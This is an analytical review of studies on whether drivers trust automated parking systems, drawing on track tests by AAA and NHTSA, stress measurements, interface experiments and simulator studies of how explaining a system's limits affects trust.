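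Researchers often infer trust from a driver's inaction, but this inference can be wrong. *Do you trust me?*, a study of evasive manoeuvres on the road, found that most drivers did nothing when the car swerved around a hazard that suddenly appeared. The study didn't include a questionnaire about trust, but concluded that the drivers trusted the system because earlier studies had linked higher trust to inaction. However, drivers also do nothing when they are startled or have no time to think. This is less of a problem in parking because the car moves slowly.

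For these reasons Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to combine behavioural measures with questionnaires. They also warn against averaging a sequence of decisions into one rate. If two drivers each intervene in two of ten trials, both have a rate of 20%. But a driver who intervened in the first two has probably grown more comfortable, while one who intervened in the last two may have just seen something alarming.

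### Would it happen in an ordinary street?

The test setting could have either raised or lowered the number of interventions. A driver who hits a trash can has little to pay for, faces no angry owner, and keeps no impatient driver waiting. Kohn and colleagues report that people become more self-reliant when they see a high risk, so drivers might intervene more beside an expensive parked car and take longer to stop doing so. But Kohn and colleagues also note that it is easier to intervene when there is little else to do. A driver in a quiet test area can give the car full attention, while the same driver in a busy street may be watching a cyclist and let the car carry on.

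It was still more realistic than a simulator, where nothing can be damaged. Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* that studies of trust need realistic risk. They had groups of two or three people use Autopilot in a Model X on the Academy's roads. Each driver first watched a five-minute training video, practised the controls and took a test, repeating the training after any wrong answer. Even so, people in 17 of the 18 groups analysed expressed vulnerability or a sense of high risk in their conversations. Training in the controls evidently didn't remove the worry, but the study had no untrained group to show how much the training reduced it.

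In 10 of those groups, the drivers also tested whether the car could handle particular situations. People parking a Tesla for the first time may do the same. Someone who presses the brake early on may be checking that it still works before relying on it. Such a driver would intervene only in the first trial, as would a driver who was frightened at first and then became confident.

The Academy's students are also an unusual sample of drivers. Momen and colleagues' participants had an average age of 24 and took part for course credit, and the parking experiments probably drew on similar people. Young students at a military academy may be quicker than most to accept a machine, and they were driving someone else's car. These differences don't cast doubt on the decline in interventions, but a retired driver in a newly bought car might intervene more often at first and take longer to stop.

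Both parking experiments used one model of car, a Tesla. Their intervention rates can't be assumed to apply to a Ford, even for drivers with identical attitudes, because the way drivers intervene affects how often they do it. Ford's system requires the driver to hold down a button, so a nervous driver can interrupt the manoeuvre by relaxing a finger, perhaps by accident. In a car that continues unless the driver acts, an equally nervous driver may never intervene.

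A fall in interventions is also not enough to show that drivers have learned when to intervene. Interventions would fall steeply whether an overcautious driver, like Driver A in the earlier example, became well calibrated like B or over-reliant like C. Researchers could tell these outcomes apart only by staging failures late in the session, after the novelty had worn off.

Walker and colleagues consider distrust of an automated vehicle that drives safely and legally a sign of poor calibration. Whether the Academy's first-time drivers were poorly calibrated therefore depends on how the car would have parked if they hadn't intervened. *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, a later study of the same car model by de Visser, Phillips and colleagues, found its automated parking error-prone, so some of the drivers' early braking may have been good judgement.

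## Do the systems park well enough to deserve trust?

In track tests that AAA published in 2015, cars with self-parking systems hit the kerb 81% less often than cars parked by hand. The systems also used 47% fewer manoeuvres, parked 10% faster and stopped 37% closer to the kerb, Insurance Journal reported. People who call drivers' distrust misplaced usually cite these results, but they are old and come from a small test. It covered five 2015 models (one each from BMW, Cadillac, Jeep, Lincoln and Mercedes-Benz) and, according to AAA, used just four drivers, who parked with and without the system.

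AAA chose cars with a wide range of suppliers, sensors and engineering approaches, so the result probably doesn't depend on one unusually good design. The drivers were AAA's own engineers, Autoblog reports, and they had backup cameras. This makes the systems' advantage more impressive, since people who test cars for a living probably park better than most. But the engineers were presumably not in their own cars, and someone used to parking the same car on the same street might have done better.

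AAA announced percentages without the counts behind them. If the engineers and the systems made equal numbers of attempts, the smallest whole numbers that give an 81% reduction are 16 kerb strikes for the engineers and 3 for the systems. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but one clumsy driver or one awkward car could explain much of it.

Stopping closer to the kerb is better only up to a point. AAA recommends leaving 6 to 8 inches, but some systems left half an inch, which risks scratched wheels and tyres and costly repairs. The systems stopped 37% closer than the engineers did, so they averaged about 7.6 inches if the engineers averaged 12, which is within the recommended range, but about 5 inches if the engineers averaged 8, which is too close.

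A car that parks in fewer moves may also pass closer to its surroundings. *The interaction between perceived safety and perceived usefulness in automated parking* compared seven settings for the distance a car keeps from its surroundings, and the number of moves the car needed varied with the setting. Some of AAA's cars could parallel park in spaces only four feet longer than themselves, which the engineers would not have attempted. This helps in a crowded city, but it leaves little room for error.

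AAA's four measures cover how efficiently and accurately a car gets into the space, but not whether it will brake for somebody who walks behind it.

### Parallel and perpendicular spaces

In the first of two studies by de Visser and colleagues, participants parked a Tesla Model X by hand and with Autopark, in both parallel and perpendicular spaces (ordinary car-park bays at right angles to the lane). The researchers compared parking success, duration, interventions, trust and workload, and tracked eye and head movements. Participants trusted Autopark more for parallel parking, and they had good reason to, because it was less efficient than parking by hand in perpendicular spaces.

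In the second study, De Visser and colleagues asked owners of cars with such features how often they used them and why they chose not to. Owners used automated parallel parking more than automated perpendicular parking, which fits the first study's results. The researchers conclude that automated parking is error-prone, that drivers' trust in it is nonetheless calibrated, and that it offers more benefit in parallel spaces.

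If they are right, some distrust is accurate, and explaining the systems shouldn't reduce it. This counts against the idea that people distrust these systems merely because they don't understand them. Most people in AAA's survey had probably never used a self-parking car, though, so they could be right only by luck.

"Calibrated" may be slightly too strong, though. Lee and See call trusting the car more where it performs better "resolution", and a driver can have that while being wrong about both kinds of space. Suppose a car succeeds in 95% of parallel spaces and 70% of perpendicular ones. A driver who expects 60% and 40% ranks them correctly but badly underrates the car in both. The owners' habits may also reflect that many people find parallel parking harder, so help with it is more useful to them even if the car is equally good at both.

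Tests of other cars by the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), support the basic finding. Fogle, Arquette and Forkenbrock (2021), in *Active Park Assist Draft Test Procedure Validation*, tested three cars, with five trials of each scenario. Arquette, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Draft Research Test Procedure Performability Assessment for Five ADAS Variants*, ran a Mercedes through each scenario once. NHTSA was checking whether its draft test procedure was workable, and warns against drawing conclusions about the safety of these models.

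| Car | Parallel: parked | Parallel: average time | Perpendicular: parked | Perpendicular: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 540i (2017) | 5 of 5 | 29.8 s | 5 of 5 | 46.8 s |
| Tesla Model S (2017) | 5 of 5 | 33.2 s | 3 of 5 | 54.0 s |
| Cadillac CT6 (2018) | 5 of 5 | 29.7 s | 2 of 5 | 38.1 s |
| Mercedes E300 (2017) | 1 of 1 | 26.5 s | 1 of 1 | 41.1 s |

All four cars took longer to park in perpendicular spaces. The Tesla and the Cadillac each failed twice to detect the empty bay, and the Cadillac once aborted parking after several attempts. The Tesla would park in a parallel space only after the testers had put down a kerb 4.6 inches high.

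How error-prone these cars look depends heavily on what counts as an error. NHTSA's criteria included finishing within 45 seconds, within 12 inches of the line marking the back or kerb side of the space, and at least 12 inches from the neighbouring cars. The three cars that Fogle and colleagues tested met all the criteria in only 6 of 30 trials. But in 25 of the 30, the car parked itself and ended up at least 18 inches from its neighbours.

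Most of the difference comes from how far the car stopped from the line. In perpendicular bays, the BMW failed every time because its rear bumper stopped about 15 inches from the line, which was three inches too far, though few owners would care. Its parallel parking was worse. It stopped about two feet from the line, perhaps because there was no kerb to measure from, and a car parked like that sticks out towards passing traffic. Some of AAA's cars made the opposite mistake and nearly touched the kerb, so a driver can't assume that every system errs in the same direction.

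Even 25 manoeuvres without damage would be weak evidence that an owner can avoid scrapes, because the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. An owner who parallel parks twice a week would want a rate far below that, because even 1% means about one scrape a year. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 manoeuvres without a scrape, all with the same system.

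### Newer cars

The cars in these tests are now eight or more model years old, and the advantage of parallel parking may not hold for later ones. Lin, Zhong and Zheng (2025), in *Goodbye to Parking Anxiety*, compared three SUVs sold in China: the Avatr 11, the AITO M5 and the Trumpchi Emkoo. A researcher familiar with the systems had each car park three times in perpendicular, parallel and angled spaces, while a colleague recorded the time and the number of steering corrections (changes of direction that required a gear shift).

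All three cars were quickest in angled spaces and slowest in parallel ones. NHTSA had found parallel parking quicker than perpendicular, so a driver who learned on an older car that automation is for parallel spaces might now be wrong. The two sets of times are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different spaces and started the clock at different moments. But each study compared the same cars in both kinds of space, so timing alone can't easily explain the reversal.

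The Avatr parked fastest in every kind of space and the Trumpchi slowest. The Avatr and the AITO needed the same number of steering corrections, while the Trumpchi needed noticeably more in parallel and perpendicular spaces, despite being the shortest of the three. Lin and colleagues think the Avatr did well partly because of its sensors, which include three lidar units (laser scanners that measure distance) and 13 cameras. But the Trumpchi and the AITO had the same numbers of radars, ultrasonic sensors and cameras, so the Trumpchi probably did worse because of its software or how smoothly it carries out its plan.

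Nine in-car systems specialists also parked each car and found 16 problems with the Avatr, 33 with the AITO and 38 with the Trumpchi, though many of these concerned the screen and controls. All three cars had trouble stopping in the middle of the space, and the Trumpchi often parked out of line with the markings. It also tended to detect only one space when there were two or more. The AITO jerked when braking and changing gear, but it detected obstacles accurately.

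These cars vary so much that it is hard to say whether "automated parking" as a whole deserves trust. An owner who trades a Trumpchi for an Avatr should probably trust the new car more, but can't tell this from the name of the feature. A maker's reputation doesn't settle the question either. The Tesla was the only car to meet all of NHTSA's criteria in a parallel space, but a Model S did badly in an informal YouTube comparison with an Audi, a Ford and a BMW, described in Supercar Blondie's *Man tests assisted parking in Tesla, Audi, Ford and BMW*. One YouTube test is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that an old ranking applies to new cars.

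Neither NHTSA nor Lin and colleagues had people park the same cars by hand, so their results can't show whether the systems park better than drivers. This gap is common. *A Behavioral Ground Truth for Exteroceptive Sensors*, which measured parking at the University of Catania's campus, notes that research on automated valet parking mostly tests algorithms in ideal or simulated layouts and often lacks measurements of people parking in real ones. It also found that parking times depend on a combination of layout, type of manoeuvre and aisle width. A fair comparison would therefore need people and systems to park in the same spaces, and a claim that cars park 10% faster than people in one car park may not hold in another.

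### A calmer way to park

A system that parks no better than its owner can still be worth using if it makes parking less stressful. At MIT's AgeLab, Reimer, Mehler and Coughlin measured the heart rates of 42 drivers as they parallel parked a Lincoln, both by hand and with Ford's Active Park Assist, which controls only the steering. MIT News reports that the drivers parked on city streets in Massachusetts and averaged 71 beats per minute with the system and 83 without it. They also rated their stress about 30% higher after parking by hand.

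The drivers were in their twenties, forties and sixties, with equal numbers of men and women, and the pattern was the same across ages and sexes. *Evaluating Driver Reactions to New Vehicle Technologies Intended to Increase Safety* (Mehler, 2013) explains that the drivers first trained and practised, then parked six more times, alternating between the two methods. Comparing each driver with themselves removes differences between drivers in fitness or temperament that would otherwise obscure a gap of 12 beats.

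Heart rate rises with physical effort as well as worry, so part of the difference during the manoeuvre may come from the effort of turning the steering wheel back and forth while twisting round to look behind. But heart rates were also lower as drivers approached the space, before the system started steering. Drivers were doing much the same work at that point, so the difference more likely reflects how they felt about the parking ahead.

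These results look quite different from those of the experiments in which first-time users of Tesla's Autopark kept taking over. The MIT drivers gave up less control because Ford's system only steered, so they could set the pace and stop at any time without overruling the car. They had also practised before the measured trials. Mehler suspects that the detailed training was important to how well they adapted, but every driver received it, so the study can't show what it contributed. Some drivers had difficulty with the technology despite the good averages. Ford also collaborated on the research.

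Lower stress benefits the driver, but it is not evidence that the car deserves trust. A relaxed driver may have more attention for a cyclist, or may look around less.

### People in the way

NHTSA's tests included a danger that AAA's left out. As the car began to back up, a mannequin the size of an average man slid into the space at up to 3.5 mph, about walking pace. The table combines the results for the four cars. It omits trials in which the car never found the space, and the Tesla's parallel-parking trials, because the testers had put the mannequin in the wrong place.

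| Where the mannequin entered | Trials | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular space | 12 | 1 (Mercedes) |
| Parallel space, rear end | 6 | 0 |
| Parallel space, front end | 9 | 4 (Cadillac 3, BMW 1) |

The Cadillac hit the mannequin in all three trials at the front end of a parallel space. The BMW brushed the mannequin's hand once and missed it by less than 2 cm in two more trials. The front end is difficult because the tail of the car enters first and the nose swings in afterwards, so an area that was clear when the car set off may not be clear a few seconds later.

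The Mercedes was moving at 0.2 mph when it touched the mannequin. It then pulled forward and kept trying to park for about two minutes before giving up. In the perpendicular trials, the BMW and the Tesla avoided the mannequin but parked in front of it, with their noses well out in the lane. NHTSA's procedure required them to abandon the attempt instead.

The cars did much better with a large object. In 31 trials, a dummy vehicle stopped behind the car and blocked its way, and no car hit it. The Tesla often did not start the maneuver. A driver who saw only these trials might reasonably conclude that the car brakes for obstacles, but that would be wrong for a pedestrian near the front of the space.

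These trials show that the cars could not be relied on to stop for a person without help. Nobody stopped the cars during the trials, but in normal use the driver is supposed to watch and brake, and the BMW displays a reminder of this before each manoeuvre. The rate of five contacts in 27 trials also can't be applied to ordinary streets, where people seldom walk into a space just as a car backs into it.

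Braking is the safest way to intervene. It stopped all four cars, after which the Tesla cancelled the manoeuvre and the others waited. Other actions had less predictable effects. When the driver pressed the accelerator, the Tesla sped up and handed back control, whereas the Cadillac and the Mercedes ignored the pedal. When the driver turned the steering wheel, the Mercedes cancelled the manoeuvre but kept rolling backwards. A driver who grabs the wheel in alarm may expect the car to stop, but in that Mercedes they would also have to brake.

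Carmakers' manuals warn about many of these weaknesses. They tell drivers to watch for moving people, low kerbs and thin posts, and to keep the sensors clean. Most of these warnings follow from how ultrasound works. A pulse from a sensor in the bumper can pass over a low kerb, a thin post sends back a weak echo, and dirt or snow can block the signal. Zhang adds children, cyclists, animals and protruding objects to the things that parking assistance may fail to detect. Protruding objects are a problem for the same reason as the high truck beds in Ford's instructions, where the sensor may measure the distance to the truck's wheels instead of to the bed that sticks out above them.

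Such lists describe what can go wrong but not how often it does. A warning that the car may not detect a pedestrian reads the same whether the car misses one in five or one in ten thousand, and manufacturers have a legal reason to include it in either case. Drivers can use the list to decide where to look, but not how much to trust the car.

### When distrust is warranted

Drivers are clearly right not to trust the systems to watch for people. Manufacturers assign this job to the driver, and the NHTSA tests show why. Newer cars may do better, but the comparison of Chinese SUVs didn't include tests with pedestrians, and an owner can't safely test this. Caution also makes sense around low, thin or overhanging objects, though none of these tests measured how often cars hit them.

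Drivers have much less reason to distrust the car when it steers into a parallel space between two ordinary parked cars. The systems AAA tested did this better than engineers using cameras, and every car in NHTSA's basic parallel trials got into the space. A driver who insists on steering will probably park somewhat less accurately and with much more stress. It is still worth checking the distance to the kerb, because the errors ranged from half an inch to about two feet.

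In perpendicular bays, the older systems mainly wasted their owners' time. They overlooked spaces or took nearly a minute over a manoeuvre that many drivers can do quickly by hand. Leaving the feature off there is not disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because the car would not have done the job well. The owner of a newer car may need to try the feature a few times in an empty car park to find out whether it works better.

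A driver who took all this into account would let the car steer but keep a foot near the brake and look around constantly. They would stop the car whenever somebody came close, including many times when it would have stopped by itself. An experimenter who counted interventions might well classify that driver as distrustful.

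## What are drivers not told or shown while the car parks?

A driver who brakes for a pedestrian during automated parking often can't tell whether the car had already detected that person. If it had, braking was unnecessary but still sensible. Drivers lack similar information at other points, from the search for a space to the final stop, and each gap can lead them to intervene or give up on the feature.

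### Before the car moves

A driver searching for a space needs to know whether the car has detected one and, if it hasn't, why not. According to Tesla's *Autopark*, a page of the Model S manual, the car finds spaces reliably only below 8 mph, needs at least three visible lines around a perpendicular bay, and does not park in angled spaces. A driver who passes a perpendicular bay at 12 mph may see the same blank screen as one who passes an angled bay at 6 mph, although only the first driver can get an offer by slowing down. A former Ford owner, used to searching at up to 22 mph, could drive past many suitable spaces and conclude that the feature rarely works.

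Late offers can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues report that the AITO M5 often recognised a space only when very close to it or already past it. A driver who gets no response beside an obvious gap will probably start parking by hand, without learning that the car was about to offer to park.

If the car displayed its planned path after accepting a space, the driver would know how many moves to expect. Tesla's system allows up to seven before it cancels. When a tight space takes five, a driver who hasn't seen the plan may think the car is stuck on the third move and brake, whereas one who has seen it will recognise that move as progress. In the AITO, a driver who thought the car was stuck would be partly right, because it made steering corrections that didn't help it park.

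Drivers also need warning of when the car will start to move and in which direction. They have just let go of the steering wheel, and an unexpected movement can startle them into braking. In a Tesla, braking cancels the manoeuvre, which can leave the driver to finish parking manually.

### While the car moves

While the car parks, the driver needs to know which obstacles it has detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people walk behind a parking car 100 times and the car would stop by itself 95 times. A driver who can't tell which times those are has to brake every time, 95 times unnecessarily. Marking detected people on a screen could prevent some of this unnecessary braking, but only if a mark reliably means that the car will brake. A missing mark may be more useful, because a driver who sees a post in the mirror that isn't marked on the screen has a good reason to stop the car.

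Drivers can't watch the touchscreen and their surroundings at once, though Tesla asks them to watch both. At 2 mph, a car moves nearly a metre for every second the driver looks at the screen. Sounds leave the eyes free but give less detail, since the same beep can mean a low wall or a child.

When the car stops, the driver needs to know whether it is changing gear, waiting for a pedestrian or unable to continue. A driver who thinks the car has failed when it has stopped for a pedestrian may take over and reverse towards that person. The same mistake during a gear change is less serious, because the driver only takes over a manoeuvre that was going well.

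If a Tesla can't continue parking, it sounds a chime and displays "Take Over Immediately". The same message appears when somebody opens a door, when a camera is dirty, when the speed exceeds 6 mph and after automatic emergency braking, so the driver can't tell from it what went wrong. The car has a separate message for a blocked camera, but a driver who overlooks it may blame the parking system. After a few such failures, that driver could well stop using the feature, even though cleaning the camera would have fixed the problem.

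Drivers also need to know what they control and what the car controls. In the Model S, pressing the accelerator during a manoeuvre overrides the car's speed, and the car then does not brake for the driver. Autopark keeps steering until the speed passes 6 mph, when it cancels. A driver who presses the pedal just to hurry the car along may not realise that they now have to brake while the car steers. Moving the steering wheel, even by resting a hand on it to help, cancels the manoeuvre, and the driver may think the car failed.

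The specialists in Lin and colleagues' comparison praised the Trumpchi Emkoo for clearly showing the distance to obstacles and giving timely feedback on each step. But it parked the worst of the three cars, so its display could make drivers more confident than its parking justifies. On the Avatr 11's screen, the picture of the car shook noticeably and was in the wrong place relative to its surroundings, so a driver watching it might brake for a collision that wasn't going to happen.

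Lin and colleagues recommend a better display of the predicted path and a clear confirmation when parking is complete. They emphasize the confirmation because people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. These recommendations come from specialists, and Lin and colleagues did not test a changed display with ordinary drivers.

### A car that announces what it is doing

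Valeo, a parts supplier that sells an automated parking system called Park4U, studied ordinary users. *Park4U Mate* describes a 2019 pilot study in which 12 first-time users, aged 25 to 65, tried a commercial 2016 car with fully automated parking. They had to work out the feature for themselves before getting a tutorial on how to activate and use it. They had trouble at every stage, from finding and choosing a space to completing the manoeuvre.

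A major frustration for users in the pilot was that starting the system took several steps. Warnings on the display also failed to keep users' eyes on the road, perhaps because users had to look at the display to read them. The car sometimes parked badly too, which better communication would not have fixed. The pilot is better evidence of how hard the controls are to discover than of what a practised owner still doesn't know.

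Some of the 12 thought voice would be the ideal way to start parking, and Valeo later built a voice assistant. The prototype car had a radar in the roof to detect who was sitting where and an ultrasonic sensor to check whether the boot was full. When the driver asked it to park, the assistant proposed a space and a way of parking in it, and gave reasons for the choice. A screen showed the conversation next to a picture of the car park, the people in the car or the proposed final position.

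The justification came from a calculation in which the software represents the car as a rectangle and adds further rectangles for the room people need to get out or reach the boot. Every point in and around the space has a penalty that depends on the space's edges and any obstacles, and the software looks for the position and angle with the lowest total penalty under all the rectangles. A baby in the back makes one rectangle larger, so the car leaves more room on that side. The prototype couldn't position itself that precisely, so it followed a simpler version of the plan, such as leaving more space on the left. Even an accurate account of the plan might therefore not match where the car ended up.

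In the main study, 35 people each sat in the passenger seat while a test driver demonstrated this assistant in a private car park. Nineteen worked in research and development on automated parking, and 16 had no such background. A researcher in the back seat asked them to think aloud.

Participants liked being told when the car was getting ready, when it was in position to start and when it had finished. One said, "I felt safe, not stressed," and added that the car had explained its positioning. But people can evidently follow the plan and still be surprised when the car moves. Some wanted more precise notice of the start, as the assistant would announce that it was in position and the car would then set off without a further announcement. One participant also complained of getting no information when the car began to move forward.

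They also complained that the assistant talked too much. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, four 20-word announcements would take 32 seconds, about as long as the cars in the American regulator's tests needed to parallel park. Participants suggested shorter sentences, lights, icons and a touchscreen for picking the space. Some felt patronised when the assistant kept suggesting better spaces after they had chosen one.

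Twenty-four of the 35 returned a questionnaire with six scales running from −3 to +3. Average scores were positive on all six, and both novices and experts gave the lowest to efficiency, which covers speed and unnecessary effort. The novices gave higher scores than the experts. The experts also lowered their scores because of how the car parked, although the researchers had asked everyone to concentrate on the assistant.

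This is useful evidence about what people want to hear from a parking car, but weak evidence about trust. Valeo was assessing its own prototype, and no group rode in the same car without the assistant. The questionnaire didn't measure trust. Its nearest scale, dependability, covers whether people feel in control and find the system secure and predictable, but a passenger can't easily judge the part about control. Some participants said that a talking car would increase trust by making it easy to learn what the car can do, but the study didn't measure whether their trust changed. Valeo's researchers acknowledge that people might react differently if they were operating the car themselves.

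The researchers had also entered the free spaces in advance and told participants that the car park had sent the information. The assistant therefore never had to find a space, one of the steps that had gone wrong in the pilot.

### Does missing feedback make people distrust the car?

*Park4U Mate* makes a stronger claim in its introduction, that without effective feedback about what the sensors detect and how the car decides, users judge the car's decisions inefficient or unsuited to the situation. That sentence has no citation, but the one before it cites the Air Force Academy's experiment with first-time Autopark users. The experiment doesn't establish the claim, because it linked trust to understanding, which can grow with practice while the display stays the same. A driver can also distrust a car without thinking that it chose a bad space.

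Shortly afterwards, the paper cites AAA's figure for distrust, 72%. Poor feedback is unlikely to explain all of this distrust, because respondents who had never used automated parking can hardly have been reacting to what its displays left out. Missing feedback more plausibly explains why some owners tried the feature and then gave it up.

People may judge the car's decisions to be poor because the decisions are poor, rather than because drivers are told or shown too little. The car in Valeo's own pilot sometimes failed, and de Visser and colleagues also found automated parking error-prone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the car's movements identical and change only what the driver sees or hears.

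### Experiments on parking displays

Very few experiments come close to testing the claim that missing feedback causes distrust of automated parking, so the evidence for it is thin. *Autonomous parking system user interface* (2021) describes eye tracking of people using a phone app with a self-parking electric Škoda, but only as a pilot demonstration. The closest to a controlled test is a pair of experiments on unsupervised valet parking from Tongji University in Shanghai, reported in *Analysing the Effects of Scenario-Based Explanations on Automated Vehicle HMIs* (2023).

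In the first, 50 people used two versions of a phone app and an in-car screen. They summoned a car, sat in a stationary simulator showing filmed city streets, chose a destination and a parking space, and used the phone to send the car to park. One version only recommended a space, for example, while the other added text explaining how the system had chosen it. The explanations covered eight points in the journey, including what the car was doing as it parked.

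| Average result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the situation (six questions) | 19.3 | 22.3 |
| Mental workload | 66.0 | 59.4 |
| Time taken to respond to recommendations | 66.7 s | 59.6 s |
| Returns to the previous step | 2.2 | 1.7 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and trust rose by about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. Trust scores also became much more spread out (the standard deviation rose from 4.8 to 7.5), so the explanations probably helped some people a lot and others little or not at all. If everybody used the plain version first, some of the gain in speed could have come from practice.

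The second experiment compared a general-purpose interface with two customised ones, using 50 people new to automated driving and 50 who used it more than two or three times a week. The new users' version had step-by-step guides and full-screen live video of the car with labels laid over it. The frequent users' version was brief and relied more on icons. Trust was 1.8 points higher than with the general version among new users and 2.0 points higher among frequent users. Satisfaction with the explanations rose more clearly, by 6.2 and 5.4 points on a scale from 5 to 35. The versions differed in several ways, so the new users' extra trust could have come from the video, the guides or the layout.

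These results make it more plausible that better information raises trust in a parking car, but they don't show that it would stop a supervising driver from braking needlessly. Participants in the simulator faced no risk of a real collision, and the only behaviour the researchers measured was how people used the screens. A user who goes back a step less often has found the app clearer, but may not have become better at judging when the car will fail.

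Another experiment used real cars, but people did the parking. In *Autonomous Driving with a Focus on HMI for Parallel Parking Maneuvers*, Leistner, Radová and Bouchner (2024) had 11 drivers parallel park with mirrors alone, with a factory-fitted aid that used colours and beeps, and with a prototype that also showed the distance in centimetres.

| | Mirrors only | Factory aid | Prototype with centimetres |
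|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Suzuki Ignis | Škoda Yeti | Suzuki Ignis |
| Average final distance from the obstacle | 127 cm | 94 cm | 90 cm |
| Average time | 47 s | 56 s | 47 s |

In the Suzuki, eight of the 11 drivers stopped closer to the obstacle with the prototype than with mirrors alone, so some form of distance feedback probably helped. The figures don't really support Leistner and colleagues' other conclusion, that the centimetre display gave drivers a better idea of the distance than the factory aid did. The average difference was only 4 cm, six of the 11 drivers stopped further away with the centimetre display, and the two aids were in different cars.

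The drivers left well over a metre when they used mirrors alone, so an automated car that stops at a third of that distance may alarm them even when it has measured the gap correctly. The warning sound could add to their alarm. The prototype's buzzer sounded continuously once the gap fell to 30 cm, roughly the smallest gap to a neighbouring car that the American regulator's test criteria allowed. In an automated car with the same setting, the most urgent warning would sound at the end of many acceptable manoeuvres, and a driver who hasn't learned to expect it would have good reason to brake.

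A display that drivers can check might increase their trust. In a driving simulator study of overtaking with 28 participants, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that those who could verify the system's information trusted it more, felt less conflict with it and rejected fewer of its manoeuvres. Parking is a different task, but the car behind, the kerb and any posts are within a few metres, so a driver can compare them with the picture on the screen before letting the car move. Seeing that the picture is right should make the driver less likely to brake unnecessarily. If a post is missing from it, the driver learns that the system may not have detected that post, which a general assurance about the system would not reveal.

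## Does learning a system's limits raise trust or lower it?

When the display leaves out a post, it shows the driver that the car has missed that post. An explanation before the first drive could warn the driver that the car may miss thin posts in general, along with low kerbs, high truck beds and pedestrians. This might lower trust, because a driver who hears that the car may miss a child has a new reason to park by hand. Or it might protect trust, because an expected failure is less of a shock than an unexplained one. Researchers have tested both predictions with adaptive cruise control and automated driving, mostly in simulators. None of the experiments in this section involved parking.

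Both predictions can be right because they concern different moments. Suppose, in an invented example, that a car parks properly in 18 of 20 manoeuvres and fails in the two beside a flatbed truck. A driver who doesn't know that the system has trouble with truck beds sees it fail one time in ten for no apparent reason, and has to be wary every time. A driver who has read about this limit may start out more doubtful, but can soon relax between ordinary cars and watch closely beside trucks. The two drivers might well give the same overall trust rating on a questionnaire after the 20 manoeuvres.

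### Level, stability and calibration

Papers on this subject often use "trust" for three different outcomes. The first is the level of trust at first use, which helps determine whether a driver tries the system at all. The second is stability, or how well trust holds up after a failure. The third is calibration, which, as far as behaviour can show it, is whether the driver relies on the system where it works and steps in where it doesn't. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) similarly distinguishes reported trust, the intention to hand over a task, actual use and understanding of limits.

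Learning a system's limits most clearly makes trust more stable. In several experiments it also improved calibration, mainly by making people more watchful, though they did not always step in sooner or more skilfully. Little evidence suggests that it raises trust at first use, and it can lower that trust.

### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Beggiato and Krems published the most informative experiment in 2013, and Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes it. They selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control. The groups differed only in the description of the system they read beforehand. One group read a correct description, another read an idealised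 description that left out the system's problems, and the third read a description that added problems which never occurred.

The drivers answered questionnaires about their trust in the system and how they thought it worked. They also did a visual side task throughout each drive. The researchers reasoned that a driver who expected trouble would put the task aside, so they used its pace to measure attention to the road.

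| Description | Trust at the start | Trust over the three drives | Attention when the system might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Between the other two | Rose steadily | Increased from the first drive |
| Idealised | Somewhat higher | Fell steadily, without recovering | Increased only after the first failure |
| With invented problems | Lower | Rose steadily | Declined by the second drive |

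The results supported both predictions. Drivers who had read about extra problems began with less trust, so a warning can lower it. But although correctly informed drivers met the same failures as drivers who had read the idealised account, trust kept rising in the correctly informed group and fell in the other.

After the first failure, drivers given the idealised description learned to put the side task aside in similar situations, so they supervised the system better even as they trusted it less. Their trust may have started too high and fallen for good reason. But the correctly informed drivers came to trust the identical system more and more on the same road, so at least one of the groups must have ended up trusting it too much or too little. The questionnaires can't show which group this was, because there is no natural way to place the system's actual performance on a trust rating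 scale.

Exaggerated warnings had a drawback that didn't show up in the trust scores. When the invented problems didn't occur, drivers tended to forget them and paid less attention in the situations the warnings covered. This did no harm here because the problems weren't real, but drivers can forget real limits in the same way.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied the question on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust rose most after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, when they had driven about 185 km in 3.5 hours. Encountering the system's limits caused no lasting fall in trust. This fits the simulator result, but everyone had read the manual, so the study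 can't show how much the reading contributed.

### What happens after a malfunction

Two other simulator experiments tracked trust over minutes, instead of the weeks in Beggiato and Krems's study, which makes the effect of a single failure easier to see. The simulated car was at Level 3, meaning that it drove itself on the motorway but could ask the driver to take over. Participants played a game on a tablet while it drove. After each automated overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7.

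In the first experiment, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive for 16 of the 31 participants. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These participants' average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, they trusted the car about as much as the 15 participants whose car had never malfunctioned.

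The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation would prevent the fall in trust. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode in case of malfunction. The table shows average trust among those who then experienced a malfunction.

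| Information beforehand | Before the malfunction | Just after it | One manoeuvre later | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Full explanation (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell by 0.47 points with the brief information and by only 0.08 with the full explanation. The groups were nearly level by the end, so the explanation prevented a dip that would have disappeared within minutes anyway. That benefit is modest in a simulator, where participants continue the drive, but it could matter much more to an owner who stops using a feature after one bad experience and so never sees it work the next time.

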